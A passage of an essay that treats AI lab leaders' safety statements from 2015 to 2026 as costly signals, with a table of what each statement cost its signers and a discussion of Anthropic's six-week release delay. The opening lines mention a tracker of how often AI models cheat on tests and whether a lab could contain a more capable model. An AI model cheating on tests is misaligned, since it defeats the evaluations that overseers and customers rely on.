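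Anthropic and OpenAI were close on these tests too, and OpenAI, the lab Anthropic's founders left, did better on one of them. A low rate of cheating doesn't mean that a company could contain a more capable model, so the tracker can't replace the index. But the tracker may do more to encourage a race to the top, because customers can use it to choose between models. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will encourage one.

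### What the statements cost the people who signed them

The leaders of these labs have also signed very different statements. The table lists the main statements from 2015 to 2026 and the downside of each for lab leaders or, where only staff signed, for the staff.

| Statement | Main demand | Lab leaders who signed or agreed | Cost to the signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter on AI research, 2015 | More research into safe AI | Musk and DeepMind's founders | None |
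| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4's level | Musk, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy | Almost none, as none was close to that level |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis | Possible embarrassment |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Freedom for staff to raise concerns | None; 13 current and former staff signed | Possible damage to their careers |
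| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | None from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta | A leader who signed would have had to oppose the company's own plans |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow automated AI research | Dario Amodei, Sutskever and others | None at once |
| We Must Pace the Frontier, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, shared limits and agreements between countries | Dario Amodei wrote it; Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported it | Some loss of secrecy for labs that admit evaluators |
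| White House Accord, September 2026 | Monitoring, outside audits and a board committee | Dario Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman and Huang | Staff time and auditors' fees |
| We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2, November 2026 | Law requiring tests and a wait before a new model helps build the next | Dario Amodei | Six-week delay to Anthropic's next model |

The 2015 letter and the extinction statement don't meet Spence's condition for a costly signal, because signing them required almost nothing of any leader, sincere or insincere. The five-month course in Autor's example fails for the same reason.

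The pause letter and the proposed ban fail as tests of sincerity for a different reason. A leader who sincerely feared AI might still refuse to stop alone and leave the field to rivals, so refusing to sign is weak evidence of insincerity. Similarly, if the employers in Autor's example demanded two and a half years of schooling, it would cost an able applicant $12,500 to raise her pay by $10,000, and nobody would enrol.

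None of the statements in the table includes a promise to stop if named rivals also stopped. Such a promise would better separate sincere leaders from insincere ones. A sincere leader could make it easily, since he wants everyone to stop, but an insincere one might have to stop when he didn't want to. The promise would need an agreed test and an inspector, or an insincere leader could make it and then deny that his rivals had stopped. Amodei came closest in November when he wrote, about building AI safely, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But that depends on Anthropic's own belief, which no outsider can check.

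Embedded evaluators come closer to meeting the condition, because a company with more to hide loses more by letting them in. This works only if they can examine whatever they choose and publish what they find, since a careless lab risks little by inviting them in under narrow terms.

Anthropic's six-week delay also has the right structure, because a company that values safety work and security loses less from it than one that doesn't. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build better protection for its models' weights.

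But the reward may have been too large for the delay to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, a rise of $14.57 each according to WPXI, which added roughly $195 billion to the company's market value. Losing all its revenue for six weeks, at the average rate of early 2026, would have cost less than $4 billion. Other news may have moved the price, and falling behind Google could cost much more than the lost revenue. But if investors reward caution this well, an insincere company has a strong incentive to imitate it.

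Amodei made his decision before he saw that reaction, but the next lab to announce a delay will know about it. Its delay will be weaker evidence as a result, though just as useful if its staff spend the time on safety. OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but it did not have to give anything up to do so.

Some employees have taken bigger personal risks than the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares there vested, has since pledged to donate his equity. To give equally strong evidence of their sincerity, Amodei and Altman would have to give up something they would miss, such as the power to decide alone when a model is safe enough to release.
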